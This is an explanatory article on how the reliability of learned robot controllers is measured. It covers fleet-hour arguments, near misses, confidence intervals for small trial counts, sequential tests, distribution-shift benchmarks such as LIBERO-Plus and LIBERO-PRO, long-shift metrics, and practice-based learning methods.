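A thousand robots working day and night accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days. To count those hours as one test, engineers have to assume that the robots run equivalent software, do similar work and report every dangerous failure. The hours must also cover the conditions in which the robots will later be used. For example, a fleet of this size that starts in April will reach 3 million hours in August, before working through a winter.

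Large fleets have demonstrated very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year before a large outage on 15 January 1990. Even after a long record of reliable operation, a fleet can still have an undetected fault that affects many machines at once.

The public also bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the true rate is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, a fleet would have about 30 in 3 million hours. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a staged approach by Bishop and colleagues, in which a company starts with limited use and expands it as safe experience builds up. This exposes fewer people to an unknown fault but slows the collection of evidence.

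The records must also show the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. If the log lists four failures without their types, they could all be harmless stops or all missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who tried to use such data cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

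### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so engineers can measure them sooner. To estimate the accident rate from near misses, they need to know how many accidents occur per near miss, and that ratio has to stay the same. An update to the robot can easily change it. Suppose a robot has 1,000 near misses a month, 990 from clumsy turns that seldom hurt anyone and ten from failing to notice children. If engineers correct the turns, near misses fall by 99%, but the robot still fails to notice children as often as before.

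Zhao and colleagues reject falling disengagement rates as proof of safety for a similar reason. A disengagement is when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. The trend is useful for planning further tests, but frequent faults are usually fixed first, so a steep fall in disengagements is little evidence that the rarest faults have been fixed.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a near miss. If a person stops the robot's arm, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers can simulate it, but the result then depends on the simulator. Near misses are still useful for finding faults, since engineers can investigate each one before anyone is hurt.

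### What 20 trials can show

Robotics laboratories usually run far fewer trials than any of these arguments require. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (November 2026) reports 20 trials per method on three tasks and 18 on a fourth. That is enough to show that a method can work, but 20 successes in 20 trials are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

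For results that include failures, researchers often report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. *DynamicManip* (2026) uses the Wilson interval. If p is now the observed success rate in n trials and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

| Result | Observed success rate | 95% interval |
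|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |

These two results are weak evidence that the first controller is better, although a paper may present it as better. The controllers failed six times in total, and two equally good controllers would split six failures unevenly about two thirds of the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites an example with a larger gap, where a difference of 18 percentage points after 20 trials each still left more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse controller was better. The Toyota Research Institute, which ran 50 real trials per task, warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

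Choosing the best of several results makes the problem worse. For each controller, *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions 20 times each and reported the best result. It acknowledges that this biases the success rates upward. If all three versions truly succeed 80% of the time, the best score will average about 87%. The confidence interval for that score doesn't account for this bias.

### Comparing controllers with fewer trials

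Robot trials are slow because someone usually has to reset the scene each time, so researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary statistical test becomes unreliable if they check after every trial and stop when the result looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Sequential tests allow repeated checks. They require stronger evidence at each check than an ordinary test would, which keeps the total chance of a false conclusion below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

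*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for results that count only as success or failure. Two controllers for folding a towel succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have shown which was better after 19 to 23 trials each, depending on the maximum set in advance. But when two other controllers placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of attempts, 100 trials each were too few to tell which was better. If those were the true rates, a reliable answer would require allowing up to about 500 trials each.

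A newer test, N-SCORE, also uses partial success. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, score each attempt between 0 and 1, for instance by the share of subtasks the robot completes. The evidence that the new controller is better starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it becomes

evidence × [1 + ξ × (new controller's score − old controller's score)].

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly each pair counts. It lies between 0 and 1, and the program chooses it from earlier results only. If the new controller is no better, the evidence does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so researchers can stop there and conclude that the new controller is better with at most that risk of a false conclusion. Suppose the new controller scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4 in every pair, and ξ is 0.5. The evidence grows by 20% with each pair and passes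 20 after 17 pairs. If neither controller ever finishes the task, a test that counts only complete successes would find no difference between them.

In a reanalysis of five real tasks from the Toyota trials, N-SCORE needed 286 trials in total, compared with 376 for STEP and 500 for the original fixed plan. N-SCORE reached no decision on one task. In simulation, it saved about 70% of the trials. Both tests require independent trials from the same mix of conditions. With partial scores, a controller that nearly always gets close to finishing can have a higher average than one that finishes more often.

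These savings are largest when the controllers differ clearly, and they shrink as both become reliable. A test with a fixed number of trials would need roughly 8,000 trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in 10,000. At two minutes per trial, testing both would take more than 500 hours.

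## Experiments that change the scene slightly

Even thousands of trials in one laboratory can't show how well a robot will work in a room that looks different. To find out, researchers measure a controller's success rate in conditions that match its training data. They then change one thing, such as the camera angle or the position of a cup, and measure again. If the success rate falls from 95% to 60% when they tilt the camera and change nothing else, the tilt accounts for the 35-point drop. Distribution shift is the term for a difference between the training data and the situations a robot meets.

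Most of these experiments use simulators, which can reproduce a scene exactly except for one detail. LIBERO, a popular choice, has 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The usual test covers 40 of these tasks, and controllers now do almost perfectly on it. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), for example, reports a success rate of 99.0%. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted too little for a person to notice.

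### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to the same tasks and tested ten vision-language-action models. The table shows success rates for two of them, OpenVLA-OFT (an improved version of the open-source model OpenVLA) and π0 (from the company Physical Intelligence). The last column shows the average drop in success rate across all ten.

| Change | What the researchers altered | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss, ten models |
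|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, moved within a 15–75° cone, or turned by 2–10° | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint positions, by 0.1–0.5 simulator units | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 points |
| Image noise | Blur and similar distortions | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new position | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 points |
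| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 points |
| Wording | Longer or less direct instructions | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background | New textures on walls and surfaces | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 points |

A camera on the robot's wrist helped when the scene camera, which views the whole workspace, was moved. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses both cameras, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts after this change, compared with 16.8% for a version with only the scene camera. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so its close-up view of an object stays much the same wherever the scene camera is. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts using the wrist view. With both cameras blacked out, success rates fell almost to zero.

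A new starting pose puts the arm off the demonstrated path from its first movement, and controllers that copy demonstrations tend to make further errors once they are off that path. This may explain why the change hurt performance so much even though the objects stayed where they were.

Combined changes also did more damage than their separate effects suggested. If one change preserves 80% of a controller's successes and another preserves 70%, the two together should preserve 56% if their effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and found that it consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. A robot moved to a new kitchen faces new lighting, a new background and a new layout at once, so testing one change at a time probably underestimates how much worse it will perform there.

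### Memorised movements

The "object layout" category includes both adding extra objects to the scene and moving the target object. Adding objects hardly affected five of the ten models, but moving the target caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues concluded that the models had learned where the target usually was rather than how to recognise it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this idea more directly with OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, a newer Physical Intelligence model. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot still reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper. They also moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once objects were moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, where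 a unit is normally a metre. π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units.

The training data help explain these results. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) note in *RageVLA* that the 50 demonstrations of each LIBERO task use almost the same layout. A controller can reproduce them by learning to find the bowl and reach for it, or by learning to move to a particular point above the table. Both strategies fit the data, and the difference only appears when someone moves the bowl.

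Memorisation is a good explanation when a robot grasps at an empty spot, because the camera images show nothing there. It may not explain every failure with a moved object. The robot may have located the object correctly but never learned the movements needed to grasp it in its new position. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from the success rate alone, so it helps to record where the hand went.

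### Ignored instructions

Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm in the LIBERO-Plus tests, possibly because the models made little use of them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks, in which the robot picks out a particular object. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that a robot given the instruction "xxx" made nearly the same movements as it had with the original instruction.

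The tests with blank or meaningless instructions are weaker evidence than the one with a new target. The training demonstrations never showed anyone refusing to act, and if a scene always appeared with the same task, doing that task is a reasonable guess. That guess is no longer reasonable when the instruction names another object in plain view.

In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed this into a stricter test in a different simulator, RoboTwin 2.0. They started a robot from exactly the same scene several times and asked for a different object each time. A controller passed only if it went for the right object every time. A controller that always chooses the same object can never pass, while one that chooses at random between two objects passes a quarter of the time. Some scenes had more than two objects, so random choice would pass 16% of the time averaged over all the scenes.

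Ten controllers passed in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes, which is below chance and suggests fixed biases toward certain objects. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6, which operated the robot through software tools, passed in 88% of the scenes, so the requests were clear and physically possible. The controllers also failed this way on unmodified training tasks, so unfamiliar scenes were not the cause.

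Each training task behind these scenes had a single goal, so the controllers never had to use the instruction to tell objects apart. Such data make the weakness likely but not inevitable, since two controllers trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour. When Li and colleagues let an agent choose the target and left the movements to the learned controller, instruction following partly recovered.

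### Which weaknesses newer models have reduced

Fei and colleagues turned their changes into a benchmark of 10,030 test scenes, and many developers now report scores on it. The next table compares two of the original results with the scores *CogACT2* (2026) reports for π0.5. All three models had trained on LIBERO scenes without the benchmark's changes.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
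| Starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 73.6% |
| Camera | 13.8% | 56.4% | 78.4% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 84.5% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.2% |
| All scenes | 53.6% | 69.6% | 84.4% |

Models have improved most on scenes with new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 96.2% on these scenes and 87.8% overall, the highest overall score among these models without extra training on changed scenes. It reports 85.7% overall for π0.5, only about two points lower. *CogACT2* reports 84.4% for π0.5, so a difference of a point or two between papers may come from how each laboratory ran the test.

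Varied training data can largely remove the camera weakness. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that its model's success with moved cameras rose from 58.1% to 95.4% after training on scenes from the LIBERO-Plus training set. In 2025, Fei and colleagues used more than 20,000 varied training runs to raise the success of a version of OpenVLA-OFT with moved cameras from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same training raised its success with new starting poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%. In both studies the training scenes contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the results show that engineers can prepare a controller for changes they expect, but are weaker evidence about changes they don't expect.

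A model's design can also help. In another simulator, *VersaCamVLA* (2026) found that unfamiliar camera positions lowered π0.5's score by 16 percentage points, but lowered the score of a model designed to handle different camera arrangements by less than one point.

Some newer models still have weaknesses that others have nearly overcome. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model that scored 77.2% with moved cameras but only 53.5% with new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds. *X-World* (2026) reports a model that scored higher overall than OpenVLA-OFT, 76.5% against 69.6%, but 16.1 points lower with noisy images. A buyer who compared only overall scores could choose the worse robot for a dusty workshop, where camera images may be noisy.

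Failure rates also show the remaining problem more clearly than success rates do. The model in *MachEmbodied-U0* failed in 1% of ordinary LIBERO attempts and 17.5% of LIBERO-Plus attempts (an 82.5% success rate). The changes in LIBERO-Plus therefore made failure more than 17 times as common.

### Swapped objects and new tasks

Newer models have made less progress when researchers swap the positions of objects or ask for a different task in a familiar scene. LIBERO-PRO tests both changes, and it also alters how the objects look and rewords the instructions. The table shows results for π0.5, a model from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), and a reasoning model from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) that learned to control robots.

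| Change | π0.5 | HABILIS Brain 0 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's appearance | 96.0% | 71.9% | 60.2% |
| Rewording | 95.8% | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Swapped positions | 20.8% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| Different task | 0.75% | 21.5% | 57.4% |
| Average | 53.3% | 51.1% | 62.1% |

The average score is misleading, because a controller that replays memorised movements can still do well when only the wording or an object's colour changes. Singh and Kanjilal point out that OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO despite solving none of the tests with swapped positions or new tasks. The reasoning model, by contrast, does worse than π0.5 on the easier changes but much better on those that require it to find the object and follow the instruction.

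π0.5's score of 0.75% on new tasks may be too low. Singh and Kanjilal report that the result depends on which instruction the controller received, and that an independent test using the instructions stored with the new tasks gave π0.5 a score of 26%. If a controller receives the old instruction and the test checks for the new goal, it fails by doing as it was told. Even the corrected score is far below π0.5's near-perfect results on ordinary LIBERO tasks.

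The two researchers' own model, RageVLA, scored 72% overall on LIBERO-PRO in November 2026 and averaged 55% on swapped positions and new tasks. They had moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations to produce more than 130,000 training runs, so a memorised path would rarely work. A separate vision program also gives the controller a list of the objects and their positions.

The model's developers tested whether the controller used this list by shuffling the positions in it and leaving the camera images unchanged. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they instead moved the target object by 28 centimetres and gave the controller correct information, it still succeeded in 86.5% of attempts. A version with a much larger movement network scored only one point higher overall, so the varied data and the position list probably matter more than size. The training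 did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and the model's weakest result was on one group of tasks with changed appearances. All these figures come from the developers and from a single training run.

Other methods have also improved results. *PREM* (2026) added a form of memory to π0.5, which raised its success rate with changed positions from 25.7% to 43.1%. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model writes and improves robot programs instead of directly choosing each movement. The system completed 95% of new tasks that involved putting a named object in a basket, but only 45% of a more varied group that included turning on a stove and opening drawers, and it failed every attempt to open the middle drawer.

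### Toyota's comparison of broad and single-task training

Varied data helped in these simulations, but collecting it with real robots is expensive. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested at the Toyota Research Institute whether broad training is worth the expense. They trained one controller on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks recorded at the institute, and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each test task. They also trained controllers of the same design from scratch on a single task each. They compared the two kinds of controller over 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated attempts by two-armed robots.

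The people who ran the real robots didn't know which controller they were testing. For each starting arrangement, they tried every controller once in random order. Between attempts, they reset the objects by lining them up with a picture of the intended scene laid over the live camera image. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger set of nearly 2,700 real attempts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them.

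In simulation, the researchers changed the lighting, camera settings and textures, and added extra objects to some scenes. On the real robots, they used unfamiliar objects and clutter, or moved the task to another robot station whose cameras were in different places. Success rates fell on most tasks, but the fine-tuned controllers were less affected. Of 16 simulated tasks included in the broad training, they did clearly better than the single-task controllers on three in familiar conditions and on ten in changed conditions.

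The fine-tuned controllers also did better on real robots, but the evidence is weaker. They were clearly better on two of three tasks in familiar conditions, in two of five comparisons in changed conditions, and when the researchers pooled the tasks. With 50 real attempts per controller in each condition, researchers can easily miss a moderate difference that they would detect with 200 simulated attempts.

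Broad training also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. When the robot had to lay out a breakfast tray, a broadly trained controller given 15% of the task's demonstrations did better than a single-task controller trained on all of them.

One exception was the fine-tuned controller for turning a cup upside down, which succeeded in only 33.5% of simulated attempts in familiar conditions. In 89 of the 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting pose, a failure that did not occur when the scene changed. The researchers tested only one trained copy of each controller, so the results don't show how much performance would vary if they repeated the training.

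The benefit depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the broadly trained controller did about as well as the single-task ones in simulation and worse on real robots in familiar conditions. This is a problem for a general-purpose robot, because its owner can't collect new demonstrations for every job. The researchers suspected that the small language component made the controller hard to direct. Early tests with larger models looked promising.

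### Comparisons on shared real robots

The Toyota team chose its own tasks and tested its own controllers. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead spread the testing over seven universities that owned the same kind of robot arm. Each evaluator chose a scene and an instruction, then ran two controllers one after the other without knowing which controllers they were. The evaluator scored each controller's progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better.

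A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is to give each controller a strength, here a and b, so that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(b − a)).

If A's strength is greater by 1, evaluators should prefer it about 73% of the time. RoboArena's own formula also accounts for task difficulty, because evaluators learn little about which controller is better when both fail at a very hard task.

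The first study made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven controllers. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five controllers on every task, for 4,284 attempts in all. The pairwise ranking matched this full comparison more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 pairs were enough for a good ranking. Evaluators can prefer one of two failed attempts, so a high rank doesn't mean that a robot is reliable.

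Atreya and colleagues report that the controllers coped well with different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, but did worse with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps. This seems to conflict with LIBERO-Plus, where success rates fell sharply when the camera changed. The difference is probably in the training: these controllers had learned from DROID, a large collection of recordings from many real places, while the LIBERO-Plus models had been fine-tuned on scenes with a fixed camera. But RoboArena's evaluators changed many things at once, so we can't tell from their results how much a new camera angle alone would lower the success rate.

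Newer projects try to fill some of these gaps. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that RoboArena used only one type of robot and made controlled experiments difficult. Its own open competition also compares controllers in pairs, and can run more of the expensive robot trials on pairs whose order is still uncertain. *RoboDojo* (2026) combines simulated tests with standardised tests on several kinds of real robot. Controllers are still far from mastering its simulated tasks. In July 2026, at least four of the 30 controllers on its ranking had average success rates below 4%. Models of the same generation can therefore have success rates close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the tasks.

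### How well simulated changes predict real ones

Some of the simulated changes are harsher than those a robot would normally encounter. A factory camera bolted to a frame won't move to twice its usual distance, and a robot with cameras in its head carries them to each new room. Other changes are too mild. A new wall texture, for example, doesn't reproduce the mirrors, steam and moving people of a real kitchen. The five difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus don't show how realistic the changes are, because Fei and colleagues based them on how often four existing models failed. Different changes may be difficult for a robot at work.

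Direct comparisons between simulation and reality give mixed results. *AnyRank* (2026) calculated how closely simulated and real results agreed in six sets of Toyota experiments, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The values ranged from almost 1 to −0.55, so in one set the controllers that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. Barreiros and colleagues also found two tasks where attempts succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the simulator had probably stopped the attempts too early.

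A 30-point loss in simulation therefore poorly predicts the loss in a real home. The simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses, such as reaching for an empty spot, that engineers can look for on a real robot.

Real tests can also be too easy. Barreiros and colleagues informally tried many kinds of change before choosing their changed conditions, and excluded those that made the robots fail from most starting arrangements. That was sensible for a comparison, but it means the results leave out the changes most likely to make a real robot fail.

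## Experiments with long runs and practice on the real robot

Most success rates in robotics papers come from single attempts, each with a fresh start. *ReSkill* (2026), for example, tested a robot ten times on each of eight tasks, such as nesting cups and sweeping a block into a dustpan. The researchers reset the scene before every attempt, and the robot succeeded in 62 of 80. A robot at work has to start each attempt with the scene as the last one left it, and keep going for hours.

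### From a single attempt to a working shift

Suppose a robot that packs parts from a bin succeeds 95% of the time after a successful attempt. A failed attempt leaves a part wedged against the side, and the next attempt then succeeds only 10% of the time. If someone tidies the bin after every failure, the robot fails in 5% of attempts. If nobody does, the share of failed attempts over a long shift is

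0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 33%.

The same controller therefore has a success rate of 95% in the laboratory and 67% at work, and its failures come in runs of ten on average. Successful attempts also change the scene, and the last few objects in a bin are often harder to grasp than the first.

The machine itself also causes interruptions. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 two-armed robots practised for most of a day, or 660 robot-hours. The researchers recorded 30 faults, one for every 22 robot-hours. Nine began in hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors, and 19 in computers or networks, so even a perfect controller would not have prevented most of them. The faults took up only 1.3% of the working time, but staff were there to make repairs.

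The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, and that a robot that is reliable over one timescale may not be reliable over another. For robots that stay in service for long periods, it recommends measuring the time they are available and how many interventions they need per operating hour.

### Tasks per hour and time between interventions

In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics proposed plotting each robot as a point on a chart, with tasks completed per hour on the horizontal axis and mean time between interventions on the vertical axis. Both figures come from the same continuous run, usually an hour long. A robot towards the upper right does more work with less help. The chart also shows the difference between a slow robot that seldom needs help and a fast one that often does, which a single number would hide.

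In Tommoro's test on a real robot, a humanoid had to take one object with each hand from two bins, which together held more than 100 jumbled objects, and drop both into a box moving past on a conveyor. Staff shuffled the objects only after five interventions in a row, and refilled the bins only if they were less than 10% full and the robot had failed three times in a row. The table compares Tommoro's controller with π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, a robot model from Nvidia.

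| Controller | Training recordings | Tasks per hour | Time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and repeated work | 79 | 95 s | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 54 s | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and repeated work | 63 | 78 s | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and repeated work, speeded up | 124 | 137 s | 82.7% |

Standard recordings stop when the task succeeds. Tommoro's operators instead repeated the task without a reset for about ten hours, so the recordings showed how to start from the state the previous attempt had left. The company also used "play" recordings, in which people steered a robot with no set task and often regrasped or nudged objects. These changes alone quadrupled π0.5's output. The company introduced both kinds of recording together, so it is unclear which one helped more.

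Each controller ran for only an hour, so luck could explain some of the differences. Habilis-β needed 26 interventions and the retrained π0.5 needed 38, but two equally dependable controllers would differ by at least that much in about one in six such comparisons. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap in completed tasks.

A simulated test shows why the two measures should be read together. Tommoro sped up the demonstrations wherever the robot's hand was moving through open space, which raised output from 251 to 573 tasks an hour but cut the time between interventions from 72 to 39 seconds. By that measure the faster robot was less reliable, and a supervisor would have to step in nearly twice as often. But it completed about six tasks per intervention, compared with five before.

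The time between interventions also depends on the rules of the test. In the simulation, exceeding a time limit triggered an intervention. The limit was 15 seconds on two tasks and 30 on the third, so a robot that never moved would average 20 seconds between interventions. GR00T N1.5 scored 20.4 seconds after standard training, with a success rate of 0.5%. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly warns that when robots stop or ask for help because a monitor detects trouble, the intervention rate is highly sensitive to the chosen threshold.

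### Learning from attempts and corrections

Recordings of repeated work show a controller how people deal with leftover errors, and practice lets it learn from its own errors. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence that combines a robot's own attempts with human corrections.

Engineers first train a controller on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.

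A second neural network, the value function, learns from these recordings to predict how many more time steps the robot needs to finish. Failed attempts count as extremely long ones. Engineers can then calculate whether a stretch of movement helped:

advantage = steps predicted before − steps predicted after − steps taken.

Suppose the network predicts 300 remaining steps. After 50 steps, 250 should remain. If the network now predicts 200, the robot is 50 steps ahead and the advantage is +50. If the robot drops the coffee holder during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 400, the advantage is −150.

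RECAP labels movements "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. It labels all the expert's corrections positive. The controller trains on everything, including the mistakes, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the software always supplies the label "positive", so the controller favours movements like those labelled positive in training. The controller can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them. Engineers can repeat the cycle, restarting from the broadly trained model each time so that the controller does not drift over several rounds.

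Human corrections show the robot how to recover from large mistakes, as in DAgger. But Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the task, and that even experts can't consistently correct subtle matters such as overall speed. The robot's own attempts provide information about these.

Practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached about 90% or more on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised output by 50%. Box assembly got slower after the first round of practice, and its output doubled only after the second.

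The researchers also tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid the shirt flat in a position from which the earlier controller often made this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. RECAP's gains probably do not come from extra data alone, because two other learning methods trained on the same T-shirt and shorts recordings barely improved on the starting controller.

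### Near-perfect results on single tasks

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts on eight tasks, including towel folding, pouring and unscrewing. The researchers trained a separate controller for each task in three stages. After the first stage, in which the controllers only copied demonstrations, they succeeded in 68% of attempts on average. Training on batches of the robots' own attempts raised this to 92%. In the last stage, the controllers kept updating as the robots practised, which removed the remaining failures.

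The 1,000 attempts cover two versions of the controllers, most of which made 50 attempts per task. By the zero-failure bound, 50 attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The longest series without a failure, 250 towels, lowers that limit to 1.2%. Pooling all 1,000 attempts would lower it to 0.3%, but a robot's record with towels doesn't establish how reliably it folds boxes. The researchers didn't test the faster version of the controller on removing a squeezed orange, which involves a tight, slippery grip, because they judged it unsafe.

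*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested whether many robots could learn from one another without further corrections. At the start, the controllers had already been trained on demonstrations and corrections, and they succeeded in an average of 81% of attempts across five tasks. The robots then practised by themselves, and the controllers were trained to copy only the successful attempts. To choose which parts of these attempts to emphasise, software took up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure, found similar moments in the successful attempts, and used them more often in training.

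The average success rate rose to 97.3%. On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. There were two failures in 120 attempts, so the 95% interval is about 94% to 99.5%. With only 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7%. When the researchers turned off the search for similar moments, it dropped to 64.2%, below the starting level, so copying more successes can make a controller worse. Training with eight robots also reduced success on two tasks.

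*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that its method beat RECAP on every task, and that RECAP scored only 75.0% on phone packing. The researchers used their own version of RECAP and gave it a single round of practice. In Physical Intelligence's tests, box assembly output rose only after a second round, so the comparison may understate what RECAP can do. The practised controllers also scored an average of 17 percentage points higher than people who operated the robots remotely. Remote control is awkward, so this does not mean that the robots packed phones more reliably than people would by hand.

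### Long demonstrations

Companies often demonstrate reliability with a single long run. In 2025 Dyna Robotics reported that a pair of robot arms had folded napkins for 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4% and no human intervention. The arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin, working at 60% of human speed (Pierce, 2025, *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*).

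The figures come from the company's own test, and reports of them differ. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports more than 700 napkins and Pierce more than 850. If the total was 850, the arms averaged one napkin every 102 seconds and failed about five times. "No intervention" therefore means that the robot carried on after its failures, which is valuable when a badly folded napkin costs almost nothing. Such robots keep going partly by trying again. The German technology outlet heise describes a Dyna laundry robot that often needed up to five tries to catch a corner of the cloth. The company's launch announcement in RoboticsTomorrow said that other models often met unrecoverable errors after an hour or two, but the company had a commercial interest in making that comparison.

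In May 2026, the company Figure streamed video of its humanoid robots sorting packages at its headquarters. The robots picked up each parcel, turned the label face down and placed it on a conveyor. Figure had planned to run them for eight hours but let them continue. After 24 hours they had sorted more than 28,000 packages, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. The run eventually reached 200 hours. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that in a separate ten-hour contest, a robot sorted 12,732 packages and an intern sorted 12,924.

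Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures" for the first day of the stream. Outside experts noticed pauses and occasional errors, according to goargulaainews's (2026) digest of a Business Insider report. Both accounts could be right if Adcock counted only events that stopped the work. Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) reports that robots left to recharge and others took their places, so the length of the stream does not measure how long one robot can work. The stream is still better evidence than an unpublished internal test, because anyone could watch for mistakes.

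Physical Intelligence's robot made espresso for 13 hours. If each attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed and one in ten failed, a run of that length would include 234 attempts and about 23 failures. A long run shows that a system can keep working, but readers also need the number of attempts and failures, and the rule for counting them.

### The cost of practice and its value elsewhere

The table gives the practice behind three of the results, after the initial training. The figures for Lei and colleagues are averages per task.

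| Study | Practice | Human help | Test beyond the practice conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, box assembly | 1,920 attempts | Labels and resets; corrections in 720 attempts | Boxes for real packaging in a factory |
| Lei and colleagues | 1,000 attempts in 12 robot-hours | 1.8 hours of demonstrations; labels and resets | 90% average success in changed conditions |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packing | 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours | Labels, resets and safety monitoring | 98.3% on two other robots of the same model |

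Training robots still takes a lot of human work. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI software, used about 131 hours of demonstrations from eight robot setups to reach 90% success at folding T-shirts, according to its *Unfolding Robotics* (2026). Practice can replace some of the demonstrations, but in all three studies in the table people still had to judge attempts and put objects back. Failed attempts can also break things. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a robot practised pushing an object that the researchers treated as fragile, and someone had to replace the object whenever it hit a wall. Before the practice began, the researchers had deliberately steered the robot into such failures to train a separate network to predict them and help the robot avoid them.

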